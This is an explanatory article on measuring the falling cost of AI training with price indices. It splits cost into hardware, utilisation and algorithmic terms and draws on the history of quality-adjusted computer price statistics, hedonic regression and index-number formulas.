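# Measuring the falling cost of AI training with price indices for hardware, algorithms and engineering

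## What does a price index for AI training measure?

A price index for AI training is a series of numbers that shows how the cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of capability changes over time. If reaching that level costs $1 million in one year and $500,000 in the next, an index that starts at 100 falls to 50. The index does not measure total spending on training, which has risen. Developers pay far more for their largest runs than they did five years ago because they keep buying more capability.

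### What a training run buys

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, roughly a short word) across trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on worked examples and on judgements of which answer is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards successful attempts.

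Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Large training runs take 10²⁴ FLOPs or more. Developers run them on accelerators, chips that perform many of these operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, when each number takes up 16 binary digits. Shorter number formats have a higher peak, so a peak figure is hard to interpret without knowing the format. In practice, the chip never reaches its peak because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes to useful computation for the model.

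Post-training's share of a run varies a lot. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million accelerator-hours for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, of which post-training took 5,000. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts post-training at about nine of the 56 days that the Allen Institute for AI needed for a fully open model.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that accelerator chips made up on average 44% of the hardware and energy cost of large training runs, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%. A developer that rents pays for all of this through one hourly price. A developer that owns its machines has to calculate an hourly price, which depends on how fast the machines lose value. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind OpenAI's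 GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but they attributed only $40 million, including energy, to the training run, because the chips kept most of their value afterwards. Costs calculated from rental prices were about twice as high on average. An index can use either kind of price, as long as it uses the same kind throughout.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models, which they define as the ten most compute-intensive at the time of release, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, now reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and training computation 5-fold. If those two rates cover the same years, the cost per FLOP is falling by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

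Reaching a given capability also takes fewer FLOPs as methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper describes an access effect, where a fixed level of performance takes a smaller investment each year, and a performance effect, where a fixed investment buys a better model. The leading developers got better models and also invested more, so their bills rose while the price of any given capability fell.

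AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) tracks the cost of training a language model over a longer period, starting with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 TPU devices for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 he beat its score on a set of 22 benchmarks for $73, using one machine with eight H100s for three hours. The cost therefore fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy attributes the fall to improvements in hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The 2.5-fold rate is a poor guide to frontier models, because GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and many of his improvements came from an open competition to train small models of the same family as fast as possible.

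### The cost identity

Dividing such a fall among its causes takes a formula for the bill. Let C be the cost of the run, P the price of an accelerator-hour, K the accelerator's peak FLOPs per hour, U the utilisation, and F the number of FLOPs that the target capability requires. Then

C = P × F / (K × U)

One hour delivers K × U of useful computation. Dividing F by K × U gives the number of hours, and multiplying that by P gives the cost in dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this formula to convert estimates of training FLOPs into money.

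DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough check. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training data that F was 2.9 × 10²⁴, which works out to about 2.5 million accelerator-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The cost estimates agree less well, at $2.9 million in the paper and $5.6 million from DeepSeek, and neither records an actual payment. Most of the gap comes from P, because the paper's estimate implies about $1.16 an hour, while DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2.

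Because the identity only multiplies and divides, logarithms turn it into a sum, and the change in cost between two dates splits into three terms:

change in ln C = change in ln(P/K) − change in ln U + change in ln F

The hardware gain is the fall in P/K, the price of one FLOP of peak capacity in a stated number format. The engineering gain is the rise in U, which means that less machine time is wasted with the same chips and the same required FLOPs. The algorithmic gain is the fall in F, the number of FLOPs required. Better training data also lowers F, so an analyst who wants to measure the gain from better methods alone has to estimate the effect of data separately.

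Suppose a developer trains a model to the same capability in two successive years, with these invented figures:

| | First year | Second year | Cost falls by a factor of | Share of the fall, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, price of an accelerator-hour | $2 | $3 | | |
| K, peak FLOPs per hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | | |
| P/K, price per 10¹⁸ peak FLOPs (hardware) | $0.56 | $0.42 | 1.33 | 22% |
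| U, utilisation (engineering) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 | 9% |
| F, FLOPs required (algorithmic) | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | 2.5 | 69% |
| C, cost of the run | $1.39 million | $0.37 million | 3.75 | 100% |

The first run takes about 694,000 accelerator-hours and the second about 123,000. An index of rental prices alone would show 50% inflation, but the new chip does twice as much work per hour, so the price of a FLOP falls by a quarter. The three factors multiply to 3.75, so the shares are in logs. In dollars, the algorithmic saving would depend on the order in which the factors were applied, at $0.83 million if it came first and $0.56 million if it came last.

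In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach divides the fall in the cost of training GPT-2 in this way, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 for a replication by Karpathy in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 11 and the reduction in FLOPs for about 3. That leaves about 2.25, which Gundlach attributes to utilisation and other engineering. This last factor is calculated from the others rather than measured, so it includes any errors in them, and there is probably at least one. The calculation takes the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second, which holds for 8-bit numbers, or for 16-bit numbers when the chip can skip half of them as zeros. The ordinary 16-bit peak, which is the fair comparison with the 2019 TPU, is half that. Using it lowers the hardware factor to 5.5 and doubles the engineering residual to 4.5, which raises the residual's share of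 the fall in cost, measured in logs, from a fifth to over a third. Gundlach also warns that the prices and the estimate of GPT-2's original training could each be off by a factor of four.

### The final run and the cost of development

The identity gives the cost of one successful training run. It has no term for failed runs, experiments, salaries or data purchases. DeepSeek said that its reported training cost of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data.

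Even for a successful run, U has to be an average over every hour billed. Ettinger and colleagues report a speed of 1,960 tokens a second per H100 for their larger model, at which 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 accelerator-hours. The main pretraining phase took about 977,000, because crashes and other engineering problems kept the machines from full speed. Using the utilisation measured while the run was going well would understate the cost by a fifth.

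Published costs often cover different scopes of work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists DeepSeek's $5.576 million in the same cost column as $2.75 million for Olmo and $0.53 million for a model called MiniMax-M1, but these three figures can't form a price index because they don't cover the same work. The Olmo figure covers 1,024 chips for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour, including evaluations and repeated post-training runs with different settings. The MiniMax figure covers the reinforcement-learning stage alone. The table also lists the Olmo cost under version 3.1, but that version needed a further 21 days on 224 chips, which the $2.75 million doesn't include.

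Development cost is a wider measure that covers everything a developer pays to produce the model. Cottier and colleagues assumed, from evidence on a few earlier projects, that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run. For the four models they studied this way, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, they estimated that research staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of development cost. They left out data purchases and data-centre buildings.

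Denain and Wu find a wider gap. By their estimate, final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their totals when they went public. These results do not really contradict the lower multiple, because a company's research budget also covers basic research, models that are never released, and chips that sit idle between experiments, which cost money without performing FLOPs. The shares are rough. For GPT-4.5, one of the OpenAI models in the sample, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which together give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

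The two costs can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, because new post-training methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Yet the computation behind the whole project probably grew, since OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An index built on C would fall steeply here, which is right for some purposes, because C is the cost of training the model again once somebody knows how. That is roughly what a competitor who has learned the method would pay, but far from what it cost the company that had to find it.

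### Who would use it

Forecasters of AI progress already work with these components. They project how many chips companies will buy, convert the chips into FLOPs, and then estimate what those FLOPs can achieve. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes 40% utilisation when converting chips into FLOPs. For the last step, forecasters often multiply training FLOPs by the algorithmic gain since some base year. The product is effective compute, which Epoch AI explains as the computation that the older methods would have needed for the same result. Separating the components matters to forecasters because chip prices could stop falling while algorithms keep improving, or the reverse.

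Regulators need the index because they write thresholds into law. The main test in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required both more than 10²⁶ operations in training and a compute cost above $100 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law dropped the dollar condition and kept 10²⁶, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counting towards it. With the invented prices above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs costs $139 million in the first year and $93 million in the second, so under the dollar condition the law would have stopped covering an identical run within a year. Falling prices do not affect a threshold in FLOPs, but such a threshold does not adjust for the fall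 in F. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOPs in the first year takes 4 × 10²⁵ in the second, which is well below the threshold.

National accountants, who compile figures such as gross domestic product, divide spending by a price index to measure how much the economy bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation for all uses, including training, in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Suppose that its spending on training also tripled, while the price of training fell 3.75-fold as in the example. The volume of training, measured in constant capability, would then rise about elevenfold. If a statistician instead divided by the hourly price of accelerators, which rose by half in the example, the measured volume would only double.

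## How do official statistics price computers that keep improving?

National accountants had to work out how to price constant capability in computers long before language models existed. Until December 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed, as Gordon (1990) recounts in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*. If a company replaced a $1 million machine with one at the same price that did ten times the work, the accounts showed no increase in real investment. The bureau then introduced a computer price index that allowed for quality. This was the main reason its estimate of inflation across the whole economy, for the three years to the third quarter of 1985, fell from 4.1% to 3.8% a year, according to the bureau's *Survey of Current Business* (1986).

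Computers are hard to price because computing usually gets cheaper through new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. A manufacturer brings out a better model at about the old model's price, and the old model leaves the shops, sometimes before anyone has cut its price. Buyers then get more computing for their money even though no single product has become cheaper.

### Matched models, overlaps and adjustments

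Price indices are built from price relatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a price relative as a product's price in the current period divided by its price in a base period. A matched-model index averages the relatives of products that were on sale, unchanged, in both periods. Since it compares each product only with itself, nobody has to judge what extra quality is worth. But a new product has no earlier price, so it can't affect the index until its second period on sale.

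An invented market with four computers shows what goes missing:

| Model | Speed | Price in first year | Price in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $200 | $200 |
| B | 200 | $400 | $400 |
| C | 200 | not yet on sale | $200 |
| D | 400 | not yet on sale | $400 |

C is as fast as B at half the price, and D is twice as fast as B at the same price. Buyers paid $2 per unit of speed in the first year, while buyers of the new models pay $1 in the second. The matched-model index only tracks the prices of A and B between the two years. Neither price has changed, so the index stays at 100.

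The index would have correctly fallen to 50 if the sellers of A and B had cut their prices to $100 and $200 to compete with the new models. The method is therefore accurate only to the extent that sellers reprice their old models. Ariel Pakes describes a related bias in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to Pc's*. Goods that are withdrawn from sale tend to be those whose market value has dropped, so an index of the goods still on sale leaves out the steepest falls.

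With overlap pricing, the agency introduces a new product into the index by collecting the prices of the old and new products in the same period and treating the price gap as the value of the difference in quality. Suppose it replaces B with D in the second year, when both cost $400. The method treats them as equally good, so the index does not fall. The problem is again that B is overpriced. If its seller had cut the price to $200, the method would have correctly treated D as worth twice as much as B.

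In explicit quality adjustment, a statistician puts a money value on the difference in quality between the old and new models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* gives a hypothetical case in which a desktop computer still sells for $1,500 but gains 32 megabytes of memory, which the bureau values at $53.95. The adjusted price has therefore fallen by 3.6%. In the invented market, D has 200 more units of speed than B. At the first year's $2 a unit, these are worth $400, so a machine like D would have cost $800 in the first year, and its price has halved. This is the right answer, but it depends entirely on a trustworthy figure for what a unit of speed is worth.

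### Hedonic regression

A hedonic regression estimates the value of characteristics such as speed and memory from the prices of many computer models. Jack Triplett, who introduced the method to readers of the *Survey of Current Business*, compared a computer to a preloaded grocery cart sold at a single price. Shoppers can't see the price of milk, but a regression of cart prices on their contents can estimate it, given enough carts with different amounts of milk, bread and eggs. Triplett calls these estimates implicit prices.

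The most common version puts the price index inside the regression. For model i in period t,

ln P(i,t) = α + Σₖ βₖ Xₖ(i,t) + δ D(t) + ε(i,t)

Here P is the price, each Xₖ is a characteristic such as the logarithm of speed, and βₖ measures how the price varies with it. D equals 1 in the second period and 0 in the first, and ε is the error term. The coefficient δ is the difference in log price between the two periods for a machine with the same characteristics, so exp(δ) − 1 is the quality-adjusted price change. Because D is a dummy variable for time, economists call this the time-dummy method.

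Running the regression on all six prices in the table gives β = 0.6 and δ = −0.21, a fall of 19%. This is better than zero but far from 50%, because the stale prices of A and B count as much in the second year as the prices of the machines that people would sensibly buy. Running it on only each model's entry price gives β = 1 and δ = −0.69, a fall of exactly 50%. A hedonic index can therefore miss much of the fall that a matched-model index misses if it uses the same unresponsive prices.

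The imputation method uses the regression only to fill in missing prices. An analyst fits the regression to prices and characteristics from one period, then predicts what a missing model would have cost in that period. The regression predicts that C would have cost $400 and D $800 in the first year, so each has a price relative of 0.5. A and B keep their observed relatives of 1. The equally weighted geometric average of the four is 0.71, a fall of 29%. If buyers have abandoned A and B, weighting by sales moves the estimated fall towards 50%. The prediction for D is an extrapolation because nobody sold a machine that fast in the first year.

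The two methods also give different results when implicit prices change. Let the regression line for log price on a single characteristic x be α₁ + β₁x in the first period and α₂ + β₂x in the second. The imputed change in log price is then (α₂ − α₁) + (β₂ − β₁)x, which depends on the machine. If memory has become cheaper relative to speed, a machine with a lot of memory has fallen further in price than one with little. The time-dummy method forces β₁ and β₂ to be equal, so it gives every machine the same rate of price change. The methods agree when the slopes are equal and every price lies on its period's line.

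Statisticians usually run the time-dummy regression on two neighbouring periods at a time and link the results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that pooling many years yields the largest sample but mixes machines with dissimilar characteristics. Short windows avoid this mixing, but their smaller samples make the coefficients noisier.

### What a hedonic index means

Statisticians used hedonic indices for decades before economists had much of a theory of them. The usual foundation is Sherwin Rosen's 1974 model of a competitive market in which buyers and sellers exchange bundles of characteristics. A hedonic regression estimates how prices in that market vary with those characteristics. Triplett explains that the implicit price of a unit of speed in such a market is proportional both to what the extra unit is worth to the buyer and to what it costs the maker. If the maker has market power,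 the implicit price is no longer proportional to the maker's cost and may be a poor measure of it.

Pakes asked how the hedonic index relates to the cost of living. He compared it with the compensating variation, the change in income that would leave a buyer exactly as well off after prices change, and gives conditions under which the index is an upper bound on it. Roughly, a buyer who can afford last year's machine at this year's prices is at least as well off as before, and may do better by spending the money differently. Under those conditions, when prices fall, buyers gain at least as much as the index implies.

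One reasonable objection is that the answer depends on which characteristics the analyst picks. One study of refrigerators found that the number of ice-cube trays was among the best statistical predictors of price, but the implied price of a tray was far above what one cost in a shop. The trays stood in for features that the analyst hadn't measured. Early studies of cars used weight in the same way. Triplett replies that these are misuses of the method, and that variables should represent what users want and what makers spend resources on. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle which measure of a computer's performance to use, and the choice can change the answer enormously, as the microprocessor example below shows.

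Sellers' list prices are often fictional, which is another objection to using regression, but this damages a matched-model index at least as much. As Gordon points out, a matched-model index also makes an assumption, namely that the price change hidden in new models equals the change for continuing ones, which is clearly wrong for computers.

### From mainframes to personal computers

Andrew Court of General Motors coined the term "hedonic" for car prices in 1939. Gregory Chow applied the idea to computers in 1967, building a price index for processors that used a regression to fill in missing prices. The official American index grew out of work by Rosanne Cole and colleagues at IBM, published in the *Survey of Current Business* alongside Triplett's article. They priced processors, disk drives, printers and displays separately, using data for 1972 to 1984. The characteristics they used for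 processors were memory and speed. They measured speed in millions of instructions a second on a typical mix of jobs, because the time a machine takes for a single instruction, such as an addition, is a poor guide to how fast it does real work. Speed ratings from different makers weren't comparable, so they included only IBM machines and those compatible with them, 67 models in all.

They also ran into the problem of models A and B, because for a while after a new technology arrived, buyers could find two machines with the same characteristics at different prices. Cole and colleagues therefore added measures of the underlying technology, such as the capacity of a memory chip, to the regressions for processors and disk drives. The Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted a composite index that used matched models where it could and regression to impute the prices of new or discontinued ones. The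 prices were list prices for a single unit, though discounts were common in the industry.

Gordon extended the series back to the first commercial machines. His index for mainframe and mini computer processors falls from 133,666 in 1951 to 100 in 1984. He gives the rate of decline as 21.8% a year, a logarithmic rate equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 20% a year. The 1951 figure is based on a single machine, the UNIVAC I. Starting in 1954 instead cuts the total fall from about 1,300-fold to about 330-fold, but lowers the annual rate only to about 18%.

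Personal computers show most clearly why price indices need quality adjustment. In *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, Berndt and Griliches (1993) found that the average price of a newly introduced model barely changed between 1982 and 1988, going from $3,618 to $3,508. Over the same years, average memory rose elevenfold, processor clock speed more than tripled, and hard disk capacity went from zero to 44 megabytes. Adjusted for general inflation, their hedonic indices fell by 20% to 34% a year, and most fell by close to 30%.

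Much of that spread comes from changes in implicit prices over time. In regressions for 1982 to 1984, a 1% increase in memory was associated with a 0.46% higher price, compared with only 0.17% for 1986 to 1988. The implicit price of clock speed rose. Quality-adjusted prices fell 28.7% a year in a single regression for all years, 30.1% in overlapping regressions for shorter periods, and 33.6% when the main coefficients could change over time. An uncertainty of about five percentage points a year is large, but much smaller than the error from ignoring quality.

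Berndt and Griliches also found that manufacturers were slow to reprice older models. A three-year-old model's list price was about 70% higher than that of a new model with the same characteristics. The older models still on sale may have had advantages that the data didn't record, such as a good stock of software. But among discount dealers the premium was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the gap came at least partly from outdated list prices.

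Matched-model indices did not always fail as badly as in the invented market. *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, estimates that from 1989 to 1992 the simple average price of a personal computer fell by about 11% a year, while a matched-model index fell by about 20% a year. Sellers were evidently cutting the prices of existing models sharply, and the matched-model index captured those cuts.

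The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the Producer Price Index (PPI) of what American producers charge, was slower than the national accountants. It started a pilot study in 1987 and began publishing experimental computer indices in 1990, according to Sinclair and Catron (1990) in *An experimental price index for the computer industry*. Triplett (2004) reports in *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes*, written for the OECD, that hedonic indices by then had a prominent place in several member countries' statistics on information technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used hedonic indices for smartphones since 2018, according to its paper on *hedonic price adjustment techniques*.

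### When Intel stopped cutting its prices

The clearest test of the two approaches comes from a period when Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, stopped routinely cutting the list prices of older chips. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters of its introduction. The share fell to about 60% for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% for later ones. As these cuts became less common, the official PPI for microprocessors, a matched-model index, almost stopped falling.

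Nobody outside Intel knows why its prices became sticky. The company may have held prices up to earn more from older models, or it may have kept cutting prices for large customers through private discounts while leaving its list prices unchanged. According to a report cited by Byrne and colleagues, Intel gave the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who doubts the discount explanation, found no break in the relation between Intel's list prices and online retail prices after 2006. But small buyers could have paid list price all along while large buyers got discounts.

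Byrne and colleagues wanted an index that would survive either explanation. They matched 177 Intel desktop chips to scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times processors on standard tasks such as speech recognition. Then they ran the time-dummy regression on neighbouring years, with the SPEC score as the only measure of quality, and used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. If older chips sell at secret discounts, this leaves out the prices most likely to be false. If their prices really are flat, it leaves out prices at which few people still buy, which a sales-weighted regression could have handled had Intel published sales by model. Either way it is the entry-price regression from the invented market, with slightly more data. The average annual changes were:

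| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI, matched models | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

While Intel was repricing its old chips, all the methods gave similar results, and the matched-model index fell fastest. The results diverged after Intel stopped. A microprocessor of constant quality that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost $78 in 2013 according to the PPI, but $11 according to the preferred hedonic index.

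The official figure of a 6% annual price fall was too small, and no regression is needed to show it. The average list price of a new chip fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while new chips got about 29% faster each year between 2004 and 2013. Since buyers were paying less for better chips, the quality-adjusted price must have fallen by more than 11% a year.

The last row of the table is more troubling for hedonic methods. It uses a regression on clock speed, number of cores, cache memory and other technical features instead of the SPEC score, and it shows a slowdown much like the official one. Around 2004, heat stopped engineers from raising clock speeds, and Intel improved performance in other ways that these variables evidently failed to capture. Yet the technical regression fitted the data better, explaining about 70% of the variation in prices, compared with 45% for the SPEC version.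 Variables that predict well which chips cost more can still fail to track what users get from one year to the next.

The dispute isn't entirely over. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm built another hedonic index from detailed chip characteristics, using both list prices and retail transaction prices, and found evidence that the decline in Intel's prices had slowed. But accepting the technical version for 2004 to 2013 means believing either that chips hardly improved or that buyers hardly cared. Byrne and colleagues find neither plausible, and their case looks stronger, at least on the direction of the official index's error. The size of the error is less certain, since using all prices instead of early ones shrinks the fall for 2009 to 2013 from 42% a year to 27%.

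### Computing as a service

Cloud companies rent out computing, storage and databases from their own data centres, so customers pay for use instead of buying hardware. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel's *The Rise of Cloud Computing* finds that quality-adjusted prices for all three products at Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, fell at double-digit annual rates from the start of 2014. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a hedonic index of AI services, the study uses hedonic indices for computing and databases and a matched-model index for storage.

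Cloud prices fell more slowly over a longer period. An earlier version of the cloud study found that the price of processing fell by about half between 2009 and the end of 2016, and the price of storage by 70% to 80%, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020). For processing, that is roughly 9% a year, compared with 42% a year for desktop microprocessors between 2009 and 2013. The chips and years differ, but some gap is to be expected because an hourly cloud price also covers electricity, buildings, networks and the provider's margin, none of which improves at the rate of a microprocessor.

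In 2018, Diane Coyle and David Nguyen built an index of Amazon's computing prices for the United Kingdom. They had too few observations for a regression, so, as Zhu describes, they divided each machine's price by its performance in EC2 compute units, a measure published by Amazon. This simple adjustment amounts to a hedonic regression with β fixed in advance at 1, so a machine with twice the performance counts as twice the product.

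When a cloud service in the Producer Price Index changes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that its price moved by the average for similar products. Sawyer and O'Bryan (2023) of the bureau acknowledge that this estimate does not account for the new service's processor or memory. They propose time-dummy regressions as a possible future method, with quality measured by either a provider's own performance benchmark or the microprocessor's characteristics.

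### Pricing an accelerator-hour

A developer who rents accelerators to train a model buys the same kind of service. Tracking the hourly price of one chip, such as the H100, compares an identical product over time and so gives a matched-model index. Like other matched-model indices, it misses the saving from a new chip that costs more per hour but does much more work, until the H100's price falls in response. Rental prices may respond faster than Intel's list prices did, because the owner of an old chip has already paid for it and earns nothing while it stands idle. Long contracts and shortages slow this response, and posted hourly prices can hide discounts, as Intel's list prices may have done.

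The hardware term P/K divides the hourly price by peak FLOPs, which is Coyle and Nguyen's method with a different unit. This would have been a poor approximation for desktop chips. The regressions for 2009 to 2013 imply that a chip 10% faster sold for around 30% more, because a person at a desk can't combine two slow processors to make a fast one. A training run already spreads its work over thousands of chips, so the developer can make up for slower chips by renting more. Two chips with half the peak FLOPs are nearly as good as one, apart from the cost of connecting them, so a β close to 1 is much easier to defend.

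Peak FLOPs is still a technical specification, however, and the microprocessor results show that specifications can mislead. If a new accelerator doubles the peak but its memory can't supply data fast enough, training runs less than twice as fast. The cost identity records the difference as a fall in U, so the total cost is right, but the hardware appears to have improved more than it did and the engineering appears to have got worse. A measured training speed, the counterpart of a SPEC score, would avoid this, but it also rises when engineers write better software for the same chip. To separate hardware from engineering, an analyst therefore has to time old and new chips on the same training job, with software tuned equally well for each.

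Idle time is another reason not to mix rental prices with owners' costs in one index. Cloud providers may keep their equipment busier than individual businesses did, according to *The Rise of Cloud Computing*. If developers move from owning to renting during the period an index covers, the cost of an accelerator-hour can therefore fall even if chip prices don't change, and a mixed index will record the drop as cheaper hardware.

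## How should price changes be weighted, chained and split among causes?

The terms of the cost identity multiply, so an analyst who follows one kind of run on one kind of machine needs no weights to combine them. Calculating P does require weights, because the hourly price of an accelerator also pays for servers, networks and electricity, whose prices change at different rates. An index that covers several kinds of run also needs weights.

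### Four ways to average two prices

Suppose developers buy only accelerators and memory. In one year, accelerator prices halve, memory prices rise by half, and accelerators' share of spending falls from 80% to 60%. The simple average of the two price relatives, 0.5 and 1.5, is 1. That would mean no overall price change, even though developers spent most of their money on accelerators, which halved in price.

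Let r be a product's price relative, s₀ its share of spending in the first year and s₁ its share in the second. The standard formulas all use these shares:

| Index | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σ s₀r | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.700 |
| Paasche | 1 / Σ(s₁/r) | 1 / (0.6/0.5 + 0.4/1.5) | 0.682 |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(0.700 × 0.682) | 0.691 |
| Törnqvist | exp Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) ln r | exp(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 1.5) | 0.695 |

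The Laspeyres index compares what the first year's basket costs in each year, and the Paasche index does the same for the second year's basket. The Paasche result is lower because buyers shifted towards accelerators, the product that got cheaper. They bought 4 units of accelerators per unit of memory in the first year and 4.5 in the second, where a unit is the amount $1 bought in the first year.

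Neither basket is a better choice than the other, so *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) recommends an average that treats them equally. The Fisher index is the one such average that also passes the time reversal test, which requires an index calculated backwards, from the second year to the first, to be the reciprocal of the forward index. The Laspeyres index fails this test because its forward value of 0.700 multiplied by its backward value of 1.467 is 1.027 instead of 1.

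The economist Henri Theil proposed a different justification for the Törnqvist index. The log of the index is the expected log price change of whatever a randomly chosen dollar of spending bought, averaged over the two years being compared. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices usually agree closely when prices and quantities change smoothly, so the choice between them rarely matters much.

The choice of basket can matter a great deal over longer periods. If accelerator prices fell by 90%, memory prices doubled and spending ended up evenly divided, the Laspeyres index would be 0.48 and the Paasche 0.19. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices would still be close to each other, at 0.30 and 0.29.

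### Chaining and chain drift

One way to avoid such gaps is to update the weights continuously. The Divisia index, named after the French economist François Divisia, weights each product's rate of price change at every instant by its share of spending at that instant:

d ln I = Σ s(t) d ln p(t)

Here I is the index and p(t) is a product's price. In *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, Oulton (2022) argues that practical indices should approximate this ideal. Nobody observes prices and spending continuously, so statisticians use a chain index, calculating a Törnqvist or Fisher index for each short period and multiplying the results. Chaining also makes it easier to compare identical products, since most chips for rent this quarter were also for rent last quarter, but few chips from 2019 are still for rent.

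The drawback of chaining is chain drift, where prices return to their old level but the index does not. Diewert and Shimizu illustrate it with figures based on a Dutch supermarket detergent. The detergent goes on sale at half price, shoppers stock up, and they buy very little once the price recovers. A second product always costs 1 and sells 100 units.

| Period | Detergent price | Quantity sold | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Fisher | Fisher, compared directly with period 1 |
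|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.872 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.872 | 0.979 | 1.000 |

The chained Laspeyres index gives the detergent a small weight when its price falls and a weight of 96% when its price doubles, returning to its original level. The Fisher index drifts less, but it still drifts because sales in period 3 are below normal, which gives the price recovery less weight than the fall. Sales return to normal in period 4, but no prices change then, so the error remains.

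Real data can produce much larger errors. In *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009) studied 15 months of sales at more than 100 Australian supermarkets. For toilet paper, a chained Laspeyres index rose by 6.7% with quarterly links and by 11,855% with weekly ones. A chained Fisher index rose by 0.4% with quarterly links and fell by 20% with weekly ones.

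Developers can't stockpile accelerator-hours, but they can postpone a run until a provider discounts idle machines, then rent little for a while afterward. A rental index that is linked frequently and uses weights based on hours sold could therefore drift in the same way.

Comparing every period directly with a fixed base avoids drift, but the number of matching products dwindles as the base recedes. Multilateral methods compare many periods at once. The best known is GEKS, named after the statisticians Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. To compare period j with period k, it goes through every period l in the data, including j and k themselves:

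GEKS(j→k) = geometric mean over all l of [Fisher(j→l) × Fisher(l→k)]

For the detergent figures, this gives 0.995 in period 3 and exactly 1 in period 4.

With GEKS, each new month of data changes all the earlier results. To avoid these revisions, Ivancic and colleagues propose applying GEKS to a rolling window of the latest 13 months and using only the change between the last two months to extend the published series. These extensions can reintroduce some drift, though far less than ordinary chaining does. Zhu extends the index of AI service prices similarly, using a hedonic regression in each window.

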